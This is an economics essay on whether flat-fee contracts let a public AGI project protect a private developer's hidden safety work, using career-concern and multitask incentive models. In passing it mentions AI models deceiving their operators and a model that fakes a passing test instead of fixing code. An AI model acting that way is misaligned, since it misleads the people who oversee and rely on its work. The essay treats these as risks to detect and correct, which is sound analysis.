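# Career concerns and reputation as incentives for AI developers working under flat contracts

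## Flat contracts for AI development and the question they leave open

In economics, career concerns are the reasons a worker or firm has to impress people who may pay for its work later. They act alongside the current contract's incentives, and sometimes against them. They may matter a good deal if a government, or several governments together, hire a private company to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for a flat fee that stays the same however impressive the resulting system is. The flat fee is meant to keep the company from neglecting safety to earn a bonus. But building an impressive system also improves the company's reputation, which can attract customers, investors and recruits. If that gain works like a bonus, the flat fee may not protect safety at all.

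Economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent. Here the principal is a public project, and the agent is a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) hired to build a new model and keep it safe. The project can easily see some of what the developer achieves, such as when the model gets a high score on a benchmark (a standard test) or solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Safety effort is mostly hidden. The project cannot easily tell whether the developer's staff spent three weeks or three days looking for ways the model might deceive its operators, or whether anyone followed up an odd result. Everyone above the technical teams depends on them to report new dangers because, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, those teams work directly with the models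 and will be the first to know.

Putting the project's own engineers in the developer's offices would help, but only up to a point. They might see that the safety testing was perfunctory, but to withhold payment for it, the project would have to prove this to a court or an arbiter, which is hard. In economists' terms, the poor testing is observable but not verifiable. A benchmark score is verifiable if the project runs the test itself, so a contract can make pay depend on the score but not on how carefully somebody looked for problems.

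### Who would hire the developers

One precedent is Intelsat, the subject of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at all economically useful mental work.) Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own a global communications satellite system together. A private company, COMSAT, managed it for the member states for its first 15 years and hired other private firms, through competitive contracts, to do the engineering. Congress had set up COMSAT in 1962, with its shares split equally between telecommunications carriers and the general public, and the US President appointed three of its 15 directors. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969.

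Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a concrete proposal with a draft treaty, though its author expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. Nine countries would found the project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to make the work attractive to the companies. A developer that takes the job would therefore get both a fee and the chance to train a model that no competitor could afford.

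Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different arrangement, a single US project under direct government control, without endorsing or opposing it. Private firms might still do the work. She notes that the government might bring developers in without nationalising them by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, although lawyers dispute how far that power reaches. A developer compelled in this way would have little say over its fee but would still have its reputation to consider.

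### What a contract can pay for

US federal procurement rules already define contract types that such a project could use. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the government and the contractor agree on a price in advance, and the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend. Under the types in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Cost-Reimbursement Contracts*, the government instead pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually plus a fee, and the types differ in that fee.

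| Contract type | What the government pays | What raises the contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | An agreed price | Spending less |
| Cost plus incentive fee | Allowable costs and a fee that a formula adjusts | Coming in below the target cost |
| Cost plus award fee | Allowable costs, a base fee (which may be zero) and an award | A good verdict from government evaluators |
| Cost plus fixed fee | Allowable costs and a fee agreed at the start | Nothing in the contract |

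Under a fixed price, every extra week of safety testing comes out of the developer's profit, so for a project that cares about safety the contract is not flat, even though the price does not rise with the benchmark score. An incentive fee creates a milder version of the same problem. An award fee rests on the evaluators' judgement, so it can in principle reward care that the project has observed but could never prove. Cost plus fixed fee is the truly flat contract. It gives the developer little reason to control costs, which is the usual complaint against it, but also no reason to save money on safety.

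The fixed-fee contract comes in two forms. In the completion form, the contractor must normally deliver a specified end product to earn the whole fee. In the term form, the contractor promises a level of effort for a set period, say 200 researchers for 18 months, and collects the fee if the government finds the performance satisfactory. The term form is flatter and suits open-ended research better. It also has an end date, and any renewal counts as a new purchase with a new fee, so the developer has reason to impress the project as at least one future customer.

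Congress caps the fixed fee at 15 percent of a contract's estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, and at 10 percent for most other work. The U.S. Code's *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures* sets the rule for defence contracts, and its *Cost contracts* sets a parallel rule for civilian agencies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.404-4 Profit* (March 2026) has the same figures. The percentage applies to the estimate made at signing, so the fee does not grow if the work costs more than expected. If an agency estimates that developing a model will cost $2 billion, the fee can be at most $300 million, even if the final cost is $3 billion. Both statutes also forbid paying a percentage of actual cost, which would reward a contractor for spending more.

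It has recently become harder for federal agencies to buy most things under flat contracts. An executive order of 30 April 2026, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed-price contracts the default and encouraged agencies to tie profit to performance, which is close to the opposite of flat pay. Research and development is mostly spared. The order exempts it from the new requirement that agency heads approve large contracts of other types, and in June Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, also dropped the special written justification for research contracts. Officials must still record why they did not use a fixed price and how they plan to move towards one in later purchases. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part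 16* (2026), a law-firm article in the National Law Review, predicts that agencies will use more award and incentive fees tied to performance. A flat contract for building a new model still looks legally available, provided the work counts as research and development. A contract for a finished commercial model would not qualify, since the regulation bars cost reimbursement for commercial products.

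### Why a flat fee can beat a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why a project might be right not to pay for a benchmark score even when it can verify one. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would work harder at preparing pupils for the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing, which the tests did not measure. On this view, it is better to pay a fixed wage.

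The same argument applies to the AI developer. Let *k* be the attention the developer gives to capability and *s* the attention it gives to safety. The developer's private cost is C(*k* + *s*), which depends only on total attention. The project can measure capability with a noisy score *x* that rises with *k*, but it has no measure of *s*. It pays a fee of β + α*x*, where β is the flat part and α, the power of the incentive, is the amount the developer earns for each additional point. The value of the work to the project is B(*k*, *s*). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this value rises with both kinds of attention and is zero if the unmeasured kind is missing, so a capable model with no safety work behind it would be worth nothing to the project.

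If α is positive, the developer can raise its expected fee by moving hours from safety to capability, without working any longer. It keeps moving them until *s* is zero, and the project gets a worthless model. A larger bonus only makes the developer work more hours on capability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in their work and will do a certain amount of it, *t̄*, without any incentive. A developer on a flat fee (α = 0) therefore still supplies *t̄*, whereas in the textbook model it would do no work. It also gains nothing by favouring one task over the other, so it has no reason to refuse the split the project asks for. The project can then get the split that maximises B(*k*, *t̄* − *k*), and this maximum is greater than zero. A negative α does no better, because it drives the developer away from capability work altogether. The flat fee is the best contract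 even if the developer is risk-neutral.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the formal result to home builders, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They use it to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely pay for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

This strong result depends on strong assumptions. If the two tasks compete only partly for the developer's attention, the best bonus for the measured task is smaller but not necessarily zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, the case for a bonus is stronger. The flat fee also depends on the developer being indifferent to how it splits its effort between the tasks. The project requests a split but never checks it, and the developer complies because it loses nothing by doing so.

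### How reputation could undo the result

Career concerns threaten that indifference. In the 1991 model, the agent chooses its efforts once, and nobody outside the contract is watching. Holmström and Milgrom thought the model best suited to studying pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A frontier developer looks further ahead, as does the agent in Holmström's separate model of career concerns.

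Suppose one more hour on capability brings the developer an expected future gain of *r*ₖ, through what outsiders come to believe about its ability, and one more hour on safety brings *r*ₛ. The developer now chooses *k* and *s* to maximize *r*ₖ*k* + *r*ₛ*s* + β − C(*k* + *s*). The flat fee β is the same however the developer divides its time, so it doesn't affect the choice. If *r*ₖ is larger than *r*ₛ, the developer moves its hours to capability, just as it would if capability work earned a bonus. The project can still ask for the split it wants, but it cannot see how the developer divides its time, and the developer now has a reason to agree to that split and not follow it. A teacher on a fixed wage would be in the same position if the local paper printed every class's test scores and better schools hired the teachers whose classes scored highest.

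How much attention moves depends on how interchangeable the hours are. If they are perfectly interchangeable, any gap between *r*ₖ and *r*ₛ moves all of them, which is surely too extreme. If they are less interchangeable, a small gap moves only a few, and the size of the outside reward starts to matter.

Procurement law already allows for the possibility that some contractors seek rewards of this general kind, beyond the money a contract pays. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a firm with a cost-sharing contract takes no fee and bears part of its own costs "in the expectation of substantial compensating benefits".

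The full argument against the flat contract has four premises:

1. Outside audiences, such as investors, customers and recruits, reward visible capability results.
2. They reward safety effort less, because they cannot see it.
3. The two kinds of effort compete.
4. Flat terms do nothing to offset the outside reward.

Nobody appears to have tested this argument on AI developers working under flat contracts, and the projects that Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse describe have not been set up. Each of the argument's four premises therefore needs its own evidence, much of which comes from other fields, and any of the four could be false.

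Outside audiences can reward only what they learn about. Investors would learn little about the developer's ability if the project kept its results secret, published them without naming the developer, or if that ability were already so well known that one more result changed nobody's mind. Forethought's proposed halt to outside frontier training would also affect the developer's incentives, because it would leave the developer with fewer places to sell its skills afterwards.

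Developers might still earn a reputation for safety effort. An auditor whose grades outsiders trusted could make that effort visible. Accidents could also partly reveal which developers had neglected safety, if they happened soon and often enough to distinguish careful developers from lucky ones.

The two kinds of effort might not compete much if safety had its own staff and computers, or if work on one made the other easier. Tools for inspecting what goes on inside a model could plausibly help with both. If work on capability made safety work easier, an outside reward for capability would raise safety effort too. A safe model being worth more to the project would not be enough to produce this effect, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis it depends on whether attending to one task makes it easier for the developer to attend to the other.

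The premise about flat terms is nearly true by arithmetic, since β drops out, but real contracts contain more than β. Under cost reimbursement, the project pays for the safety staff, which gives the developer one less reason to skimp on them, though it doesn't affect what the developer's best people focus on. The project can also decline to renew a developer's contract because of carelessness it has seen but could never prove. And the contract can restrict outside activities, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentive pay. If terms like these are strong enough to outweigh the gap between *r*ₖ and *r*ₛ, a contract can keep its flat fee and still protect safety.

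## Career concerns: how future reputation rewards present effort

Economists at first saw career concerns as a solution to managers' weak incentives to work hard. The managers of a large company usually own little of it, and shareholders who spread their money over many firms have little reason to watch any one closely. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that managers work hard anyway because other employers judge their talent by how well their firms do. Similarly, a coach may earn the same this season whether the team wins or loses, but the results affect the next club's offer.

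Fama's argument depends on three conditions. Employers must be unsure how talented a manager is and how much he likes to take it easy, so that they have to judge him by his results. They must draw sensible conclusions from those results. And they must change his future pay enough to outweigh what he gains by slacking. Fama admitted that this last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

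He therefore worked through a case in which the changes are large enough. A manager's productivity drifts unpredictably from year to year, interest rates are zero, and employers set each year's wage at their best estimate of what the manager will produce. Suppose they move their estimate halfway towards each new result. If the manager's carelessness costs the firm $100 this year, his wage falls by $50 next year, $25 the year after, $12.50 the year after that, and so on, for a total loss of $100. He pays the full cost of his carelessness, as an owner would, although his contract contains no bonus or penalty.

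Fama also saw that career concerns could make the incentive to work too weak or too strong. A manager with few working years left loses little future pay by performing poorly. A young economist's incentive may be too strong, because the quality of one article can matter more to her future salary than it does to the publisher. An AI developer hired for a flat fee could well be in the same position.

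### Why the agent works although nobody is fooled

Holmstrom (1999) formalized Fama's argument in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. He wrote the paper in 1982, and economists used its model for years before a journal published it. The two-period version in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) is the easiest to follow.

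Leave safety aside for now, and let *k* again be the developer's effort on capability and *x* the result that outsiders see. The result is the sum of three things:

*x* = *θ* + *k* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the developer's ability, which carries over to the next period, and *ε* is random noise, which does not. Outsiders see only the total. The developer knows its own effort but is as unsure of its ability as everyone else. Before the result comes in, everyone believes that ability is normally distributed with mean *m* and variance *V*, and that noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance *N*.

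The developer receives a fixed fee for the first period. In the second period, customers compete to hire it and pay what they expect it to produce. The second period is the last, so the developer makes no effort in it, and its pay equals customers' estimate of its ability.

To estimate that ability, customers have to guess how much of the result came from effort. Call their guess *k̂*. They subtract it from the result and compare what is left with the *m* they expected. Any surplus must come from ability or luck, and for normal distributions the best estimate credits ability with a fixed share of it:

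*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

If ability varies much more than luck, *w* is close to one, and customers take a good result as strong evidence of a good developer. They mostly ignore the result if luck varies much more than ability.

Now consider the developer's choice. It can't change the customers' guess, because they never see its effort. If it works one unit harder than they think, the result rises by one unit, and they credit *w* of that to ability. Its pay next period rises by *w*. A gain next period is worth only a fraction *δ* of the same gain today, so the reputational return on one more unit of effort is

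*r*ₖ = *δ* × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

The developer works until the cost of one more unit of effort equals this return. If effort *k* costs *k*²/2, the cost of one more unit is *k*, so the developer chooses *k* = *r*ₖ.

Customers can do the same calculation because they know the developer's costs and what it hopes to gain. They therefore guess its effort correctly, and on average they pay the developer exactly what its ability is worth. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race, since the developer still can't stop making the effort. If it did, customers would subtract the effort they expected and take the missing output as a sign of low ability.

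Suppose the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, the variance of ability is 4 and the variance of noise is 1. Customers credit four fifths of any surprise to ability, so effort is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the developer secretly did nothing, its result would fall by 0.72 on average and its later pay by 0.576, which is worth about 0.52 today. It would save effort worth only about 0.26, so it would be worse off. If the variance of ability were 1 and the variance of noise 4, customers would credit only one fifth of a surprise to ability, and effort would drop to 0.18.

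The efficient level of effort in both cases is 1, because each unit of effort produces one unit of output, and more effort is worthwhile until the next unit costs as much as the output it produces. The developer makes less effort than this because the reward arrives late and customers mistake part of the effort for luck. *Career Concerns and Multitasking* (Acemoglu, 2024) calls these two causes leakages.

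Economists call this kind of effort signal jamming, a name that Holmstrom credits to Fudenberg and Tirole. Benchmark scores are a likely place to find it. Suppose everybody assumes that developers tune their models to a popular benchmark and that the tuning adds five points. Investors then take five points off every score. A developer that doesn't tune its model still loses the five points and looks worse than it is, so each developer tunes, even though they might all prefer to stop.

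In Holmstrom's model, effort raises output as well as the score, whereas tuning an AI model to a test may raise only the score. Holmstrom makes a similar point about students, who in some economic models work hard for grades that reveal their talent but learn nothing useful from the work.

### Why the incentive fades, and what revives it

The developer works because outsiders are unsure how good it is. If they already knew, they would attribute a good result to luck or effort, and neither would be a reason to pay more next time. Each new result makes them surer, so each one counts for less. In the example with variances 4 and 1, the first result gets a weight of 0.8 in outsiders' estimate of ability. With two results, each gets a weight of 0.44, and with ten, each gets about 0.10.

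In Acemoglu's three-period version, effort in the first period is rewarded twice, because the result affects pay in both later periods. Its return is 0.9 × 0.8 for the second period plus 0.81 × 0.44 for the third, which comes to 1.08. The return to effort falls to 0.40 in the second period and zero in the last. Acemoglu compares assistant professors, who still have to earn a permanent post, with professors who already have one.

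If ability stayed the same forever, effort would eventually fall to zero. Holmstrom therefore assumed that ability shifts by a random amount each period, so old results go out of date and outsiders never finish learning about it. In time, each new result reduces their uncertainty about ability by as much as the latest shift increased it, and effort settles at a constant level. With a discount factor of 0.9, Holmstrom's formula gives steady effort of about 0.46 if the variance of each shift is a hundredth of the variance of the noise, and about 0.85 if the two variances are equal.

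How much an established AI developer still has to prove depends on how far its ability shifts from one generation of models to the next. Its reputational incentive to put in effort returns only if outsiders become less sure how well it will build the next model. Progress alone doesn't have this effect, because everyone expects the next generation to be better, and outsiders learn nothing from an expected improvement about which developers are good.

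A new generation of models probably changes a developer's ability, but only partly. Methods change, senior researchers leave to join competitors, and a much larger training run can bring engineering problems that nobody has had to solve before. But money, computers, data, the ability to recruit and many of the staff carry over from one generation to the next. Nobody seems to have measured how large the change is. One could start by checking how well a developer's rank in one generation predicts its rank in the next.

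If a developer's long record has reduced the variance of its ability to 0.1, and the variance of noise is 1, the two-period formula gives an effort of only 0.08. If a new generation then adds 2 to the variance of ability, effort rises to 0.61, not far below the 0.72 in the first example. A project that hires a famous developer shouldn't assume that fame has made the developer indifferent to its next result.

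Outsiders also learn more from a result when they can compare it with others. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that other people's results help separate a worker's own contribution from outside circumstances. If five developers release models in the same spring and all do well on a new benchmark, the benchmark was probably easy. If only one does well, investors learn something about that developer.

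Such comparisons would be harder under Forethought's proposal, which calls for an unusually large training run and a halt to frontier training elsewhere. Outsiders could struggle to tell how much of an impressive result came from the developer and how much from the extra computers. If this raised the noise variance from 1 to 4 while the ability variance stayed at 4, the developer's effort would fall from 0.72 to 0.45.

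But Dewatripont and colleagues show that outside the simple model, blurring the information can make people work harder. Their first example is an exam for which employers learn only whether a student passed or failed. A student close to the pass mark may have more to gain from a little extra work than she would if employers saw the exact grade. A well-known unsolved mathematical problem could have a similar effect on a developer whose model is close to solving it.

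### Is reputation a high-powered incentive?

Dewatripont and colleagues think that career concerns are particularly strong in government, where formal bonus schemes are often crude and officials work with elections, promotions and later private-sector jobs in mind. A developer on a flat contract with a public project has even weaker formal incentives. But the strength of the developer's career concerns depends on how much they gain from a slightly better result, not on how weak the formal incentives are.

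With variances of 4 and 1, the developer gains 0.72, as much as it would from a bonus of 72 percent of its extra output. Most people would call that incentive high-powered. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström warns that powerful financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. With the variances reversed, reputation is worth only an 18 percent bonus, which is hardly high-powered.

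In Holmstrom's steady state, reputation never makes people work too hard, meaning past the point where another hour's output is worth the effort. This holds when output is a simple sum of ability, effort and noise, and ability keeps shifting. Effort reaches the efficient level only if the agent values future pay as highly as present pay, which is the special case in which Fama was right. The two-period formula has a similar ceiling, since the return cannot exceed *δ*. The claim that reputation makes developers work too hard therefore needs a further premise.

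Youth is one candidate, since the newcomer in the three-period example puts in 1.08 units of effort when 1 would be efficient. It does so because outsiders know little about it and it has longer to benefit. Holmstrom thinks this is the usual pattern early in a career. The only supporting study he could cite, by Medoff and Abraham, suggested that younger workers were more productive, but he did not find its evidence overwhelming. The premise of a little-known newcomer also fits a start-up better than a developer that has released many models.

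The rewards may also rise more than proportionally with perceived ability. In one of Holmstrom's examples, output is effort multiplied by ability, so hard work is worth more from a talented agent. If ability is 2, one more unit of effort produces 2 more units of output. It also makes the agent look more talented, and a more talented agent would work harder next time. When the variance of the shifts in ability is 1, the return through future pay is 2² + 1 = 5, before discounting. The agent gains more than twice what its effort produces, so it works far too hard. An agent of low perceived ability can work too little. If ability is 0.5 and the variance is 0.1, the return is only 0.35, although the effort produces 0.5.

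Holmstrom suggests that matching people to jobs produces rewards of this shape. If employers give the most important jobs to whoever seems most able, a small rise in perceived ability can bring a large rise in pay. The same might happen among AI developers if most big customers wanted the model they thought best and cared little about the runner-up. If customers were willing to buy from several good developers, the rewards would be closer to proportional.

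The future market may also be larger than the present job. The basic model assumes that a unit of ability is worth the same in both periods, but a developer might work on a modest public project now and sell worldwide afterwards. If ability is worth three times as much in the later period, the reputational return to effort also triples, and effort rises from 0.72 to 2.16. The last units of that effort cost more than twice what they produce. The developer produces 2.16 units of output at a total cost of about 2.33, so the work destroys value, whereas efficient effort would produce 1 unit at a cost of 0.5.

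However, a large future market doesn't always lead to excessive effort. When the variance of ability is 1 and the variance of noise is 4, tripling the stake raises effort only from 0.18 to 0.54, well below the efficient level. Forethought's proposed halt would also shrink the later market. Excessive effort is therefore most likely when a developer's ability is still in doubt, its results are easy to interpret and it expects a much bigger market later.

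Even a small return on capability can exceed the return on safety, so excess effort may not be the right concern for the safety of the project's model.

### Other reasons to work without a bonus

A developer that works hard on capability for a flat fee may have reasons other than its career. Researchers may find the problem so fascinating that they would work on it even if nobody else ever heard of the result. This intrinsic motivation is one way to understand the work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent does without any incentive. Other researchers may want people to know about their work because they enjoy prestige for its own sake, as a scientist can enjoy a prize that will never raise her salary or help her find another job.

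The developer and the project may also have an unwritten understanding, which economists call a relational contract. The project renews the developer's contract as long as it is satisfied, and the developer keeps it satisfied because renewal is worth more than a few months of slacking. Unlike career concerns, this arrangement doesn't require any doubt about the developer's ability, since the project is rewarding good conduct rather than revising an estimate of talent. It also doesn't require any outsiders, but both parties have to see what happened and care about the future of the relationship.

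The ratchet effect gives the developer a reason to hold back. If a team reaches this year's target easily, the principal may set a higher one next year for the same pay, so workers who foresee this avoid doing too well. A developer on a flat fee might worry that if 200 researchers produce a remarkable model in 12 months, the project will expect 150 to produce the next one. This works against career concerns, which motivate the developer to do well because a good result raises what others will pay.

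These motives are hard to tell apart by watching a developer work, but they lead to different predictions when circumstances change. The table covers two such changes, one where the project sees the result but keeps it from everyone else, and one where the agent has no further work ahead of it.

| Motive | The project keeps the result secret | The agent is about to retire |
|---|---|---|
| Career concerns | Effort falls | Effort falls |
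| Relational contract | Effort continues | Effort falls |
| Ratchet effect | The agent still holds back | The agent stops holding back |
| Pleasure in prestige | Effort falls | Effort continues |
| Intrinsic motivation | Effort continues | Effort continues |

Secrecy would not remove career concerns entirely, because the project itself may be a future customer and still learns about the developer's ability. Secrecy would also have to last to have much effect. If it delayed outsiders' reward for the result from one year to five, the reputational return in the first example would fall from 0.72 to about 0.47, and the drop would be smaller for a more patient developer.

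Some evidence supports the prediction about retirement. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, reasoned that chief executives close to retirement have little reputation left to build, so their contracts should tie pay more closely to performance. Data on executives' pay and their companies' stock-market results supported this. However, the finding is about how companies write contracts and doesn't directly show that executives with long careers ahead of them work harder.

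Fund managers in the early 1990s provide more direct evidence of a change in behaviour. Acemoglu describes a study by Chevalier and Ellison, who found that the prospect of dismissal gave these managers career concerns and that the younger ones held more conventional portfolios. Career concerns seem to have affected their choice of investments, not just their effort, which fits Holmstrom's separate analysis of risk-taking.

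Career concerns may be stronger for an AI developer than for its chief executive, because a company has no retirement age. In one of Fama's examples, a manager can sell the right to all his future wages, so his wealth changes as soon as his reputation does. People can't usually sell their future wages, but a company's owners can sell their shares. If a good result raises the share price, an owner who plans to leave next month still gains from it, as long as buyers expect the company's ability to outlast the people who are leaving.

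## How a visible task draws effort from a hidden one

Career concerns can make a developer work harder on capability, but this harms safety only if the extra work replaces safety work. That depends on how difficult it is for the developer to do both.

### Why indifference is weak protection

The flat contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis works because the developer doesn't care how it splits its time. For example, a developer might be willing to put 1,000 researcher-weeks into a project without any bonus, and find a week on safety exactly as easy as a week on capability. The project requires 600 weeks on capability and 400 on safety.

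Suppose outsiders notice only capability, so that a week spent on it is worth one dollar more to the developer's future than a week spent on safety. Each week of safety work is equally easy to move to capability, and each move gains the developer a dollar, so the developer moves all 400 weeks. This eliminates the safety work for a total gain of $400, on a contract that may be worth hundreds of millions.

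Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. A project that can't measure safety has to rely on reducing the reward for capability. A flat fee removes the project's own reward for capability but doesn't change the rewards from investors and customers.

Real work is rarely so interchangeable. Someone who is good at raising benchmark scores may be poor at spotting signs of deception, and the hundredth researcher a developer moves to capability work will probably be less suited to it than the first.

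### When the tasks compete only partly

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, used a cost function that allows one task to draw effort from another. Their example is a doctor who can treat more patients or spend longer with each one. The hospital can pay by the number of patients treated. It can't write a contract for quality, but other hospitals hear about a doctor's quality through professional networks, so quality matters to the doctor's career.

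Their cost function works for the AI developer too. Call effort on capability *a* from here on, because the letter *k* now has another job, and call effort on safety *s* as before. The developer's cost is

*a*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *kas*

The two squared terms make each task harder the more of it the developer does. The last term links the tasks, and *k* measures how strongly they compete. If *k* is zero, work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier. If *k* is 1, the burden on the developer depends only on total effort, and the tasks are interchangeable again. If *k* is negative, work on one task makes the other easier.

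Let *R*ₐ and *R*ₛ be the reputational returns on one more unit of capability effort and one more unit of safety effort. With a flat fee β, the developer chooses *a* and *s* to maximize

*R*ₐ*a* + *R*ₛ*s* + β − (*a*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *kas*)

One more unit of capability effort costs *a* + *ks*, and one more unit of safety effort costs *s* + *ka*. The developer keeps adding effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals its return:

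*R*ₐ = *a* + *ks*

*R*ₛ = *s* + *ka*

Multiplying the lower equation by *k* and subtracting it from the upper one removes *s*, and the same trick the other way round removes *a*. The solution is

*a* = (*R*ₐ − *kR*ₛ) / (1 − *k*²)

*s* = (*R*ₛ − *kR*ₐ) / (1 − *k*²)

Effort can't be negative, so if the formula gives a negative number for safety, the developer does no safety work and sets *a* equal to *R*ₐ. As before, the fee β doesn't affect the result.

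| *k* | *R*ₐ | *R*ₛ | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and estimate nothing. Nobody knows the values for a real developer.

When *k* is 0.5 and the reward for safety, *R*ₛ, stays at 0.6, halving the reward for capability from 1 to 0.5 raises safety effort from 0.13 to 0.47. Total effort falls from 1.07 to 0.73. A project that judged the developer by its apparent total effort would therefore prefer the larger reward for capability, even though it leads to far less safety work.

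Acemoglu applies the same result to evidence on incentives. He cites Lazear's study of a large car-glass installer, where productivity rose 35 percent when the company replaced fixed salaries with pay per piece, though some of the rise may have come from a change in who worked there. The number of windows installed would rise whether or not the installers were taking less care. Similarly, one would expect benchmark scores to jump whether a developer had kept up its safety work or abandoned it.

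The developer does some safety work only if *R*ₛ is greater than *k* times *R*ₐ. The reward for safety must be more than half the reward for capability when *k* is 0.5, and more than nine tenths of it when *k* is 0.9. The developer may therefore put no effort into safety even when it carries a real reward, as in the table's second row.

*R*ₛ can also include researchers' own motives, such as enjoying safety work or caring about safety. If these motives contribute 0.6 and outsiders give no credit for safety, the first row of the table still applies. Researchers would put in 0.6 units of safety effort if capability work earned no reward, and none once that reward reached 1.2. Hiring conscientious people therefore helps, but a large enough outside reward for capability can still eliminate their safety effort.

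Partial competition between the tasks also weakens the flat contract, even when both earn equal rewards. The developer is no longer indifferent about how to split its effort. It has one best split, so it has no reason to follow a request from the project for a different one. If both tasks earn 0.6 and *k* is 0.5, the developer puts 0.4 into each. A project that wanted three quarters of the effort to go to safety couldn't get it just by asking.

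### How precise a safety record has to be

In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, outsiders learn about a single ability from several results at once, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. In a simplified version, they see a capability result and a safety record, each equal to ability plus effort plus noise. The discount factor and the variance of ability then cancel out of the ratio of *R*ₛ to *R*ₐ, which equals the noise variance of the capability result divided by that of the safety record.

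The developer works on safety only if this ratio exceeds *k*, so if *k* is 0.5, the noise variance of the safety record must be less than twice that of the capability result. A thorough outside inspection might meet this condition, but a year without accidents almost certainly would not, because careless developers also have years without accidents.

Kaarbøe and Olsen also find that when one result becomes noisier, outsiders pay more attention to the others. If developers tuned their models so heavily to popular benchmarks that the scores meant little, a good safety record would count for more. But this requires outsiders to see a safety record, and Kaarbøe and Olsen's assumption that outsiders observe quality is the one that fits AI developers worst. Assuming that both results reveal the same ability is also a stretch, since a company could be brilliant at training models but mediocre at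 testing them.

### Do safety and capability work compete?

Some safety work uses resources that capability work also needs. Testers need the finished model, so two more weeks of testing can mean that outsiders see it two weeks later. If a competitor gets the same result in those two weeks, the developer's result becomes weaker evidence of exceptional ability. Computers running safety experiments can't train the model at the same time. Cost reimbursement covers the computers for either use, but it doesn't make more of them available in a busy month. The researchers who know best how a model was trained are likely to be good at both finding its faults and improving it.

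Other safety work improves capability. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, which makes it more useful to customers and easier for its operators to control. Similarly, a model that fakes a passing test instead of fixing the program is both untrustworthy and bad at programming, so a developer has commercial reasons to correct this behavior. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with capability, which is consistent with this overlap, although such benchmarks may partly measure capability rather than safety.

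In the last row of the table, *k* is −0.5. Kaarbøe and Olsen don't consider a negative *k*, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis allows for tasks that help each other. The developer puts 0.67 units of effort into safety, even though outsiders give it no credit for safety, because safety work makes its capability work easier. A bigger outside reward for capability would then increase safety effort, and the argument against the flat contract would fail.

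But one developer does both kinds of safety work, and the kind that helps capability can draw effort away from the other. Suppose the developer trains the model to follow instructions and also searches it for hidden dangers. The training helps capability (*k* = −0.5), the search competes with it (*k* = 0.5), and the two safety tasks don't affect each other. The developer earns 1 for capability, 0.6 for the search and nothing for the training.

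Without the training task, the developer would put 0.13 into the search, as in the first row of the table. With it, the developer puts 1.33 into capability, 0.67 into the training and nothing into the search. The training makes capability work easier, so the developer does more of it, and this makes the search too burdensome to be worth starting. Total safety effort rises fivefold, so a count of hours spent on safety work would show an improvement even though nobody is looking for hidden dangers.

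An average *k* for all safety work would therefore be a poor measure of the danger. Safety work is most at risk of neglect when it adds nothing to capability and may delay a result, as with searching a model for deception or deciding to hold back a finished one.

One response is to separate the two jobs. A safety team with its own staff and computers competes less with capability work, though it still needs the newest model, the attention of senior managers and a say over the release date. If separation reduced *k* from 0.5 to 0.1, a developer with *R*ₐ at 1 and *R*ₛ at 0.4 would raise its safety effort from zero to 0.30. But separation only protects an existing incentive to work on safety, so if *R*ₛ were zero, the developer would do no safety work even with *k* at zero.

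Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that the second worker has no better-rewarded task to favour. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that two agents who share responsibility for both tasks have weaker career concerns than agents who are each responsible for one, because outsiders can't tell whom to credit. Whether sharing is better depends on whether career concerns were too strong to begin with. Two developers working jointly on one AI model might therefore have less incentive to focus on capability, but also less reason to protect a reputation for care.

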